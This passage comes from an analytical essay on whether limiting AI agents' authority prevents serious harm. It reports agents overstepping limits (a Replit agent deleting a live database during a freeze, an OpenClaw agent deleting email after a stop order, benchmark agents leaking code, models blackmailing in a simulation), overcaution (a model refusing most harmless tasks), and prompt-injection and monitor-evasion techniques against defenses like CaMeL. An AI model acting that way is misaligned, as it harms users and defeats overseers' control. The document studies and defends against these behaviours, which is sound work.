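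A defender of the claim could object that Lemkin had no way to grant the agent less authority. SaaStr says that the single database was Replit's normal arrangement at the time and that enforcing a real freeze was impossible on the platform. By Jarmak's reasoning about coarse bundles, anyone who used Replit that month needed the extra authority. But the bundle was a product decision, and Replit soon changed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

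Snoeck used this incident to argue that agents sometimes need permissions broad enough to do such damage. Replit's redesign is evidence that this agent didn't need them, since it can build the same apps using a separate development database. His argument is stronger once a finished app has customers and someone has to change the structure of the live database, because an agent doing that work can lose data by removing the wrong column. Replit now lets users restore the live database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on its Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

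A planning mode is a real limit only if software enforces it. Crane mentions that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in how its Plan Mode enforced restrictions. The user in that case had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", but the agent kept running commands.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her email. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (her posts are reproduced in Willison 2026). Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces its earlier conversation with a summary when its working memory fills up. The instruction was lost in the process, according to Yue, and the agent began deleting messages.

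Her screenshots show that she told it to stop several times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it kept issuing commands, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

The agent only needed to read the messages and write a list. Google lets users give a program read-only access to Gmail, and with that access the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction. So for the task as Yue worded it, the harm came from authority the agent didn't need.

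But her wording also implies a second stage, when the agent would carry out the suggestions she approved, and that stage requires deletion. A small program could store the list of approved messages and let the agent delete only those. The list would remain intact when the agent's memory filled up. This narrower design still prevents the harm, but it requires some extra engineering that few people would do for their own email.

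People may want the convenience of an agent that acts without asking. OpenClaw's website opens by promising that it "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). An agent that clears an inbox without asking has to choose which messages to delete, and the same authority lets it delete the wrong ones. For this task, the harm needs no more authority than the task does, which supports the claim. A limit of 50 deletions a day would keep each day's mistakes small, but clearing 10,000 old messages would then take 200 days.

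The loss was probably modest, because the visible commands put messages in the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. Yue doesn't mention in her quoted posts whether she restored them. In a reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident because the same routine had worked on a "toy inbox" for weeks. The toy inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so she could learn very little from those weeks about the later failure.

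### Trading without a limit

The agents in these three cases all used a right that their immediate tasks didn't need. Two older cases, which didn't involve AI agents, are harder to dismiss for that reason, because the damaging acts were the kind the program or person was there to perform.

On August 1, 2012, an automated trading system at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost the firm more than $460 million. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's order router took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled each parent.

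Knight was replacing a router function it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched the old function on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, they started the old function instead. That function had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when the parent order was full, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending child orders indefinitely.

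In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced 4 million executions, nearly 19,000 per order. Knight unintentionally ended up owning $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others.

Limiting what the router could access wouldn't have helped much, because it needed the connection to the exchanges, the right to trade those stocks, and the use of the firm's money. But it didn't need the ability to trade more than customers had ordered. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control on the router's output, such as one comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it. With such a control, the router could still have filled 212 orders badly, but it couldn't have bought billions of dollars of stock.

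A cruder limit would also have removed most of the loss. Many of the unwanted trades accumulated in an account for which Knight had set a limit of $2 million, without connecting the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in all, so Knight lost about 7 cents for each dollar. At that rate, stopping at $2 million would have cost about

$2 million × ($460 million ÷ $6,650 million) ≈ $138,000.

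The true figure might have been somewhat higher, because some orders would already have been sent, or lower, because smaller purchases move prices less. Either way, more than 99.9 percent of the loss depended on authority the job did not require.

The choice of what to limit matters a great deal. The router accounted for at least 1 percent of all trading in listed US shares, so a cap on its total trading would have had to be enormous to let it work on a busy day. A cap on trades that matched no customer's order could have been small, because few occur in normal operation. The invoice firm faces the same choice between capping the day's payments and paying only invoices that match an order.

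Senior staff at Knight were also watching and noticed the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. Before the opening, 97 automated emails had pointed to the fault, but staff generally didn't read emails of that type. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, the firm would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second, too fast for anyone to intervene without an automatic stop.

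Knight's case therefore supports the claim only for a fairly small D. The authority to trade was enough to lose about $100,000, which would be serious for a small firm but trivial for Knight. The $460 million loss required authority to trade without limit.

### A maintainer's ordinary rights

On March 29, 2024, the programmer Andres Freund warned a security mailing list about a backdoor, or hidden way in, that someone had planted in the code library of xz, a widely used compression program. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described how he noticed that logins to some machines through ssh, the standard program for controlling servers remotely, were using too much processor time, and traced the problem to the library.

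The backdoor was in the project's own code, so Linux distributions that included the new version passed it on to their users. Someone had changed both the public repository, where the code is kept, and the release files that distributions download. Part of the backdoor was only in the release files.

Freund, quoted in a reply from Delalande (2024), thought that the person who had made the changes was either directly involved or the victim of a serious system compromise. He considered the second less likely because the same person had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. In the same discussion, Liguori (2024) inferred that the attacker also had the key that signs the project's releases. Whether the maintainer was malicious or hijacked, the damage came through the ability to change the code and publish new versions, which anyone maintaining a program needs.

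The xz attack needed essentially no more authority than maintaining the library did, and that authority was enough to endanger every server that ran the altered library in the way the attacker intended. The loss was much smaller than it might have been, because Freund found the backdoor while it was in Debian's development version. Users could go back to a release before 5.6.0. But he found it by investigating slow logins, not through any control on what a maintainer may do.

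Critics of the claim can point to one piece of excess authority, the attacker's control over the release files. If an automatic service had built each release from the public repository, the attacker could not have hidden part of the backdoor in those files. That would have made the attack easier to see but would not have prevented it. The attacker also adjusted the exploit through an ordinary change to the repository, which anyone could inspect.

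Requiring a second maintainer to approve every change could have done more, but only if that reviewer recognized a backdoor disguised as a fix. Limiting most contributors to proposing fixes wouldn't remove the problem, because someone still has to accept the proposals and publish releases.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Task | Authority held | Authority needed | Loss and recovery | Same harm with only the authority needed? |
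|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Fix a fault in staging | Full rights over the hosting account | Access to staging | Over 30 hours of disruption; data recovered | No |
| Replit, 2025 | Build an app, then answer questions during a freeze | Changing and deleting live data | A test database; during the freeze, reading only | About 2,400 records, recovered by rollback | No |
| Inbox, 2026 | Suggest emails to delete | Deleting any email | Reading email and writing a list | Emails sent to the trash; probably recoverable | No, but yes if the task is to clear the inbox unasked |
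| Knight Capital, 2012 | Fill 212 customer orders | Trading in any quantity | Trading the quantities ordered | Over $460 million | No; perhaps $138,000 with a $2 million limit |
| xz, 2024 | Maintain and release a program | Changing the code and publishing releases | The same | Backdoor in two releases; found early | Yes |

Only the xz case fully supports the claim, and it involved a person rather than an AI agent. In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the agent had more authority than its task needed, and both companies responded by changing the platform, not the model. Whether the inbox case supports the claim depends on whether the agent's task was to suggest or to decide. Whether the Knight case does depends on how large a loss must be to count as serious.

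The three agent cases do not show that AI agents do harm only when people give them too much authority. All three involve deletion, where the claim that useful authority is enough for serious harm is weakest, because few tasks require an agent to delete live data permanently and copies can make up for most deletions. The claim is stronger where an agent chooses who gets paid, what outsiders may learn or which code goes live, but none of the three cases involves such a choice.

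The descriptions of the tasks also favor the critics somewhat. They cover only what each user wanted when things went wrong, whereas companies often want an agent that can take on whatever comes up. If PocketOS had asked its agent to look after all its systems for a year, the agent would sometimes have needed rights over the live database. But it would not have needed them on that Friday, and permissions that expired after each job would still have prevented the loss.

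### Which incidents become public

The cases above are famous because they were dramatic. People are more likely to notice and report an agent that deletes a company's database in nine seconds than one that pays a duplicate invoice. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of harm that comes from excess authority, because excess authority allows larger and stranger losses, while harm done with only the authority the task needed tends to look like ordinary work.

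Suppose that in one year agents cause 1,000 losses of $5,000 each within their necessary authority, and 20 losses of $1 million each through excess authority. If the press reports one in a thousand of the small losses and half of the large ones, the public sees one small loss and ten large ones. Excess authority then accounts for 91 percent of reported incidents but only 2 percent of all incidents. It also accounts for 80 percent of the money lost ($20 million of $25 million), so a firm that reads the news and narrows its agents' access is acting reasonably, but it would be wrong to infer that the remaining authority is safe.

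Incident databases inherit this bias when they rely on published reports. The public AI Incident Database has entries for both the Replit and PocketOS deletions, which make the events easier to find but don't show how many less visible incidents went unreported. Databases can also preserve early errors. Someone using the OECD's entry on PocketOS to count cases of permanent data loss would wrongly include the company, which got its data back. In a legal commentary that blames the incident on poor controls, Mondaq notes that media reports don't usually mention the recovery.

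The opposite bias is also possible, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about their worst failures, whereas neither Crane nor Lemkin had an employer who could stop him from posting. Some large losses may therefore never become public, including some that would support the claim because they came from authority the task needed.

Security companies see more of these private incidents, but they also sell protection against them. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of Check Point, a security company, suggests that "many more incidents" like PocketOS are happening quietly in businesses around the world. He may well be right, but the article gives no number or method for counting them.

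When a vendor does publish a number, its meaning can depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Suppose a survey finds that 300 of 500 companies have had an "agent security incident". If 270 of them mean only that an agent opened a file it shouldn't have or that a filter blocked an attack, then 30 companies suffered a loss, which is 6 percent instead of 60. The sample may also be skewed, since companies with a security problem may be more likely to answer a security vendor's survey. Even an accurate count of losses can't be used to test the sufficiency claim unless someone has recorded, for each loss, what the agent was asked to do and whether it could have done it with narrower authority.

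## How far authority can be narrowed before the work fails

Experiments can show whether an agent needed a particular power, which incident reports usually leave open, because experimenters can remove the power and run the same task again. If the agent still finishes, the power was excess authority for that task. If every narrower grant makes the agent fail, the remaining grant is close to A(t), and the harm still possible under it is the floor that the sufficiency claim is about.

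### Removing tools

The coarsest limit determines which tools an agent has at all. Many agents connect to outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and they usually receive every tool that those services offer. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how many of the tools the work requires. Their system removes tools in a sandbox, a test environment that it can reset after each run, and records how often the agent still succeeds. For a given task and a given set of other tools, the necessity of one tool is

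necessity = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

In one case, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading files, its success rate fell from 93 percent to 5 percent. Without the tool for creating reports, it fell to 8 percent. Removing the command line, file deletion or email made no measurable difference. The assistant had used the command line in 31 percent of its unrestricted runs, but without it, the assistant read copies of the logs instead. An administrator who relied on usage records to choose which tools to keep would have kept the command line, a very powerful tool that the job didn't require.

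PRISM groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role one set of tools. Across 325 tasks from three public benchmarks, this reduced the average number of tools per role from 45.7 to 9.9. The agents completed 79.4 percent of the tasks with all the tools and 78.2 percent with the smaller sets, a difference that could easily be chance. The four language models tested were all from 2024, and a newer model might need even fewer tools, or do more harm with the ones it kept.

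Luo and colleagues also report that the blast radius fell from 100 percent to 15.9 percent, but they define the term differently from Jarmak. They mark a tool as high-risk if its effects can't be reversed or if it can send data out. Then they work out which tools can pass useful output to which others. Their blast radius is the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach starting from the worst permitted tool.

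The blast radius is the share of an agent's original high-risk tools that are still within reach, regardless of how much each could lose. If an agent started with 21 such tools and can still reach one, its blast radius is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, whether that tool files bug reports or sends money. An invoice agent that had lost every high-risk tool except the payment tool would score very well and could still lose $50,000 a day.

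In a more informative test with 486 prompt injections, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2 percent of cases when it had all the tools, and in 6.1 percent when it had the smaller sets. Most of the failures with the smaller sets came from tasks that required the agent to change something. Removing tools works very well until only those needed for the job are left, as the sufficiency claim predicts.

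### Conditions on each call

A finer kind of limit leaves a dangerous tool in place but restricts when the agent can call it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, withhold such a tool until it is the next step towards the goal and certain facts are already on record. For example, the agent can't send an email until "recipient confirmed" is on record, or transfer money until "payment confirmed" is. Only trusted sources, such as the user or a verification step, may enter these facts, so the text of an email the agent has read can't add them.

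The RiskGate benchmark uses 100 tools, 182 tasks and a simulated agent that obeys any planted instruction if the tool for it is available. All the attacks succeeded when every tool was available, and 25 percent succeeded when the agent had only the tools for the next step. None succeeded when the system also required facts such as "recipient confirmed" to be in the record, and the agent still completed every task. Seven real language models showed the same drop from 25 percent to zero. But the rate went back up to 25 percent when attackers could forge those facts, so the protection depends entirely on who can write to the record.

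The perfect completion rate is weak evidence of how the method would perform in real offices, because Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, tools and attacks themselves. The 25 percent is just the share of their stress tests that contained a dangerous shortcut. They also acknowledge that their method can't prevent misuse of a tool after it has been authorized, or stop the agent from giving an authorized tool the wrong details. For example, the method doesn't check the amount of a payment once "payment confirmed" is on record.

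In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets. By default, none of them checks the model's amounts and account numbers against a policy before calling the tool. In a demonstration with a mock payment service, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's.

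His remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that uses no language model. It allows a call only if the tool and any restricted details, such as the recipient, are on approved lists, the amount is under a ceiling, and the call carries a key that helps prevent repeats, where the policy requires one. It refused all 48 of his prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could read why its earlier calls were refused and try again. An early version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic that never counts as greater than the ceiling.

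ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but ten are too few to show that it rarely blocks honest work. A check that wrongly blocked a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6 percent of the time. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a better idea of how much work is lost. It tested conditions on each call with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that combines everyday office tasks with planted attacks. Task success fell by 8.6 percentage points, even though the test simulated a person approving some of the blocked calls.

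ScopeGate's rules resemble the invoice firm's caps and supplier lists, but ScopeGate checks each amount separately, so twenty payments of $10,000 would all pass a $10,000 ceiling. Catching them requires a rule about sequences, and therefore a record of earlier steps. Li and colleagues' system, which lets users approve groups of actions, keeps such a record. If an agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive, the system can block the email because the archive came from that file. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved.

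### Rules about where data may go

Tracing a file into an archive and then into an email is a simple case of information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data by its source, for example as secret or untrusted, and gives the same label to everything derived from it. It then refuses any call that would send labeled data where a policy forbids. The best-known design of this kind for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It has three parts:

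1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out.
2. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages. It has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or a summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the policies.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarize them, and emails the summary to the colleague. An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add another recipient, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the notes.

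Planning without seeing the data makes the work harder. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 professional tasks, in which an agent could delegate parts of the work to four specialized agents. Using CaMeL without any policies about data lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, so better models seem to lose less.

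Policies about data usually cause more tasks to fail. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies enabled, and they report similar results for a system called TypeGuard. *SPA* (2026) measured the effect of its own flow rules, while Luo and colleagues compared CaMeL with an unrestricted agent.

| System and tasks | Completed without the rules | Completed with them |
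|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking (Garby and colleagues) | About twice as many | 18 of 48 runs |
| TypeGuard, Slack messages (Garby and colleagues) | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| *SPA*, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| CaMeL, three benchmarks (Luo and colleagues) | 79.4%, with no defense | 77.1% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) also ran a version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. All these tests of CaMeL come from researchers with competing systems, who may not have configured it as well as its designers would. The loss in usefulness evidently also depends heavily on the testers' choice of tasks and policies, since Luo and colleagues found a drop of only 2.3 points.

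In *SPA*, the flow rules stopped about 53 percent of the runs, typically because the plan used output from an untrusted tool as an input to a more sensitive one. An agent that pays bills has to do this, because the amount and the account number come from a document that an outsider wrote.

Some results are more favorable to restrictions. In *Environment Steering* (2026), flow rules raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 points and lowered attack success by 23.7 points, though they blocked some safe actions by Kimi K2.5, which was already close to perfect. In *APPA* (2026), the agent receives suggestions after a refusal for finishing the task in a permitted way. Without these suggestions, its success on long office tasks fell to 35 percent, though no attack succeeded with or without them. Some of the lost task success in other tests may therefore come from agents giving up when a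 rule blocks them, rather than from tasks that need the forbidden step.

Better engineering has drawbacks too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports that the adapted agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as an undefended one. Misleading content on the screen could still deceive the agent, and stricter checks for such content also flagged ordinary pages.

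### Labels that spread

Rules on where information can flow become more restrictive as a task goes on. Once an agent has read something sensitive, a cautious system has to treat everything the agent later writes as sensitive too, because it can't determine which parts of a model's output depend on which parts of its input. If the agent passes its text to a second agent, the system has to treat what that agent later writes as sensitive too.

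In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this spread of labels in a simulation without language models. They varied the number of agents, the connections between them and the division of tools in more than 9,000 artificial tasks. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped. Using more agents also helped, but it can add many links to monitor. If every agent is linked directly to every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Labels still spread under the ideal arrangement for each task, so a long task needs some way to remove them.

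Passing work between agents can also cause the opposite failure, in which a label disappears. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put its own instructions and the summary, including the planted text, into one message to the agent that sends notifications. The notification agent treated the whole message as instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels fixed the problem.

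An agent that can't open a confidential file may be able to approve another agent's access to it, and reviewing each agent's permissions separately may miss the combination. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) concludes from this kind of case that firms should review agents together. No measurements support the theory yet, but it applies Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority to a whole organization.

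### What passes every rule

The planning model in Garby and colleagues' agent can remove a label by writing an exception into the program, which marks one piece of untrusted data as acceptable for one purpose. The agent needed these exceptions for tasks such as paying a bill whose details were in a file. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks with exceptions allowed.

Both of those attacks succeeded on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A flow rule can prevent this only by forbidding payments based on files, which would also prevent the task. CaMeL's designers saw the same failure in their own tests and considered it outside the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop. The invoice agent has the same problem on a larger scale, since a document from outside determines who gets the money.

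Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by whether the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the honest task would never use. In 97 of them, it did. In the other 47, about a third of the total, the authority that the honest task needed could already be enough for the attack to succeed. This is one of the few direct counts of this kind, but it isn't an estimate of s(D), the share of valuable tasks that permit serious harm, because the benchmark's designers picked the attacks and banking suits the claim unusually well.

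An agent can cause this sort of harm without an attacker. It can promise an approved supplier a price the firm can't honor, change the checkout page so that it miscalculates discounts, or pay a real supplier in full for faulty goods. In each case, the tool, the recipient and the source of the data are all permitted.

More rules would catch some of these acts. The email tool could reject any price that isn't on the firm's list, but it would still send an email containing a threat. An automated test could compare each discount with the advertised one, and the payment program could hold payment until someone records that the goods are acceptable. Each rule leaves fewer harms, and those that remain depend more on judgment.

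Untrusted text can also influence a plan without adding anything to it. If the program pays urgent invoices today and holds the rest until Friday, a supplier can get paid early by writing "urgent" on every invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering", and CaMeL permits it because both branches were in the original program.

### What a monitor can enforce

There is also a mathematical limit on rules of this kind. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can do nothing except halt the program. He showed that the policy must judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs. In addition, any run that breaks the policy must do so at some definite step, and nothing the program does later can make up for it. If σ is a run that breaks the policy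 and σ[..i] is its first i steps, then

for some i, every run that begins with σ[..i] breaks the policy.

A monitor can enforce a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a certain file, for example, by halting the program just before the first such message. It can enforce rules about amounts, recipients and sequences in the same way. It can't do this for "the agent eventually pays every genuine invoice", because however long a supplier has waited, the agent might still pay tomorrow, so the rule is never definitely broken. With a deadline, the rule is broken at a specific moment, but halting the agent then won't get the supplier paid.

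Secrecy cannot be expressed as a policy that judges each run by itself. An email reveals an account balance if the agent would have written something else had the balance been different, and a single run doesn't show that. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this type in CaMeL, which labels a variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the program skips a step because the balance is high, the variable that step would have changed stays unlabeled. An email that depends on that variable can then reveal that the balance was high.

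A monitor can avoid such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy of the right form, such as "no email after reading the balance", but this also blocks harmless emails. Flow rules prevent some work only because the monitor has to enforce a stricter policy than the one people want.

Schneider's result supports the sufficiency claim less than it seems to. An agent that pays a false invoice does so at a definite step, and nothing it does later changes the fact that it paid. "Never pay a false invoice" therefore has the form of a rule that a monitor can enforce. Missing information prevents enforcement. If the payment system records the same steps whether or not a consultant did the work, a monitor that relies on those records has to treat true and false invoices alike.

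The firm can sometimes supply that information, as it did with its delivery records. The recorded steps will never include the agent's purpose, but this matters mainly in cases like consulting bills, where no recorded fact can replace judgment.

The theorem also applies only to monitors that watch a program as it runs. CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program in advance, so a checker could examine every branch before the first step. Garby and colleagues suggest this kind of analysis as future work.

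### Rules written for each task

A fixed set of rules for a whole job has to be loose enough for the most demanding task in it. A language model could instead write new rules for each request. If someone asks the agent to pay the paper supplier's March invoice, the model could permit one payment to that supplier, up to the price on the order. The grant would be close to A(t) for that one payment, without an administrator writing anything.

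Luo and colleagues also wrote rules by hand for each type of task, using Progent, a system that enforces policies on tool calls. Agents using these rules completed 76.3 percent of the tasks, slightly fewer than with PRISM, and had about twice the blast radius. But PRISM has to choose a role from the wording of the request, which it did correctly 94.6 percent of the time. In 6.8 percent of sessions, its confidence was low enough that it prompted the user before granting more authority.

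Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model shouldn't write its own limits, because planted text that corrupts the agent's actions could corrupt the limits too. He would keep anything a model produces out of the policy, even if the model produced it long before the task. This seems stricter than necessary to protect against planted text. The agent that Garby and colleagues built writes its exceptions before it reads any outside text, so that text can't affect them. But writing the exceptions early doesn't help if the model is careless or has bad aims. Garby and colleagues admit that nothing prevents an over-permissive planning model from granting exceptions freely.

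One of their CaMeL runs, with the policies off, shows how this can happen without any bad intent. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so that the program could carry out any instructions in the file. This satisfied the request, but it also let an attacker who controlled the file choose which tools to call, which CaMeL's design is meant to prevent.

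The problem came as much from the request as from the model. When a user delegates a decision, a rule written in advance has to allow every answer the agent might reach. If the model narrows the rule after reading the file, text in the file can influence the new rule. An agent told to "handle this month's invoices" has the same problem, because neither the user nor the model knows yet whom the firm owes.

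Li and colleagues use a language model more cautiously. A user can state a limit in ordinary words, such as that the agent must never send files from outside the project folder to external recipients. The system translates this into a formal rule that no later approval can override. The translation might be wrong, but a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and people can test it before the agent starts. Li and colleagues object to letting a model judge every call by itself, because its decisions can vary between runs and are hard to audit.

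Generated rules therefore reduce excess authority in jobs that consist of many specific requests. For delegated decisions, they mostly move the judgment from the agent to whoever writes the rules, which helps little if the same model writes the rules and acts as the agent.

### What benchmark averages leave out

Most figures from these experiments are averages over benchmark tasks, whereas H(A(t)) is a maximum. The averages can mislead about both how much work restrictions prevent and how much harm they still allow.

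A success rate gives every task the same weight. If 95 of an agent's 100 tasks are summaries worth $1 each and the other five are purchases worth $1,000 each, a rule that blocks the purchases lowers the success rate by only 5 points but removes 98 percent of the value. Restrictions may well block high-value tasks disproportionately, since flow rules reject plans that use outside information to take consequential actions. PRISM's loss of 1.2 points amounts to about four tasks out of 325, and how much that loss matters depends on which tasks they were.

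Success rates can also fall for reasons unrelated to restrictions. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks.

The attack figures have a different weakness, because a benchmark contains only the attacks someone thought to include. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the same test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general robustness, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model tested in a large exercise. *APPA* leaves out AgentDojo, partly because frontier models already resist its attacks, which leaves a defense nothing to improve.

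Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of 0.4 percent, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A determined attacker would also look for attacks unlike those in the benchmark.

A claim about the worst case needs evidence about which acts are possible. The obedient agent in RiskGate comes close to providing this evidence, because it does whatever the attacker asks unless it lacks the tools. If a bank refuses every payment above $10,000, no run of the agent can make a larger one, so nobody has to sample runs to check. The firm can estimate H(A) by listing what the agent may still do and working out how much harm each act could cause.

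## Whether alignment and competence can be relied on for what remains

If the sufficiency claim is right, an agent can still do serious harm after a firm has narrowed its authority as far as the work allows and added other checks. The firm then has to rely on the agent's alignment and competence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly describes alignment as the company's primary way of preventing its models from misbehaving, with monitoring as an additional layer. Whether this reliance is reasonable depends on how often agents do things nobody authorized.

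### How often agents exceed plain instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* introduces AuthorizationBench, 286 tasks that measure whether agents stay within what a user's instructions allow. The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which a real agent had overstepped, and made the other 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each task specifies the instruction, the criteria for finishing, and the acts that would exceed the instruction. In one task, a user asks why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent exceeded its authorization by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

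The test environment doesn't block oversteps, but every task has a safe way to finish. The agent can question a simulated user, who refuses any overstep the agent proposes but never volunteers where the limits are.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The models overstepped in 19.2 percent of runs overall, with rates ranging from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3 in another. More reasoning made almost no difference on average, but the harness sometimes did. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 percent of runs with OpenAI's software and 18.9 percent with Anthropic's. A firm that switches its agent's software may therefore alter how the agent behaves, even if it keeps the same model.

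The overall rate includes some tasks with an attacker, so the researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the agent faced a malicious planted instruction or an ordinary pressure. Agents went beyond what the user allowed in 17.6 percent of runs with the planted instruction and 23.5 percent of runs with the ordinary pressure, which shows that they can overstep without an attacker. Companies train models specifically to resist planted instructions, which may explain the lower rate in those runs.

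They also overstepped almost as often when doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy as when it wouldn't. In 91 matched pairs, the rate was 17.9 percent with such harm and 20.8 percent without it, a difference that could be chance. Across the whole benchmark, about 12 percent of runs contained an overstep in a task where it would do direct harm, though the researchers didn't measure how large the harm would be.

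The paper goes too far in inferring that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one. Every test task was based on a case in which an agent overstepped, and puts pressure on the agent to do so again. Most office work probably puts less pressure on it. On the other hand, the judges looked only for oversteps listed in advance, and each run lasted at most five minutes, while an agent that works all day has more opportunities to overstep.

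A bigger difficulty for the sufficiency claim is that these agents had more authority than they needed. When a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace, it searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. An operating system that confined it to the workspace would have prevented this, and a read-only forum account would have prevented the code leak. The benchmark therefore measures what agents do when they have room to overstep. An agent with only the authority it needed would have fewer chances to do so, but the benchmark doesn't measure what it would do with those chances.

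Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness and kind of task, though agents may ask more often when a limit is obvious. Asking also takes up the user's time. *DelegationBench* (2026) points out that AuthorizationBench counts only overreach, so an agent that asked about everything could score very well on it. *DelegationBench* also cites SteerBench-Work, a test of models as judges, in which the models wrongly held up authorized work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

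Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is closer to the sufficiency claim's main concern, because the harm came through authority that an office agent needs. In a simulated company, models with ordinary email access sometimes used it for blackmail. Being able to read the company's mail and write to its staff is enough to threaten an employee, and a limit on recipients would not help if the victim is a colleague. The company was invented and the models date from 2025, so the experiment is evidence that such misuse is possible, but not that it is common in offices now.

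### Payments, leaks and deletions

OpenAI's system card gives separate rates for different kinds of harm, which is useful because the sufficiency claim is stronger for some kinds than for others. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but there was always a safe route. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction on when the agent should stop and get the user's approval. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes for two of the models.

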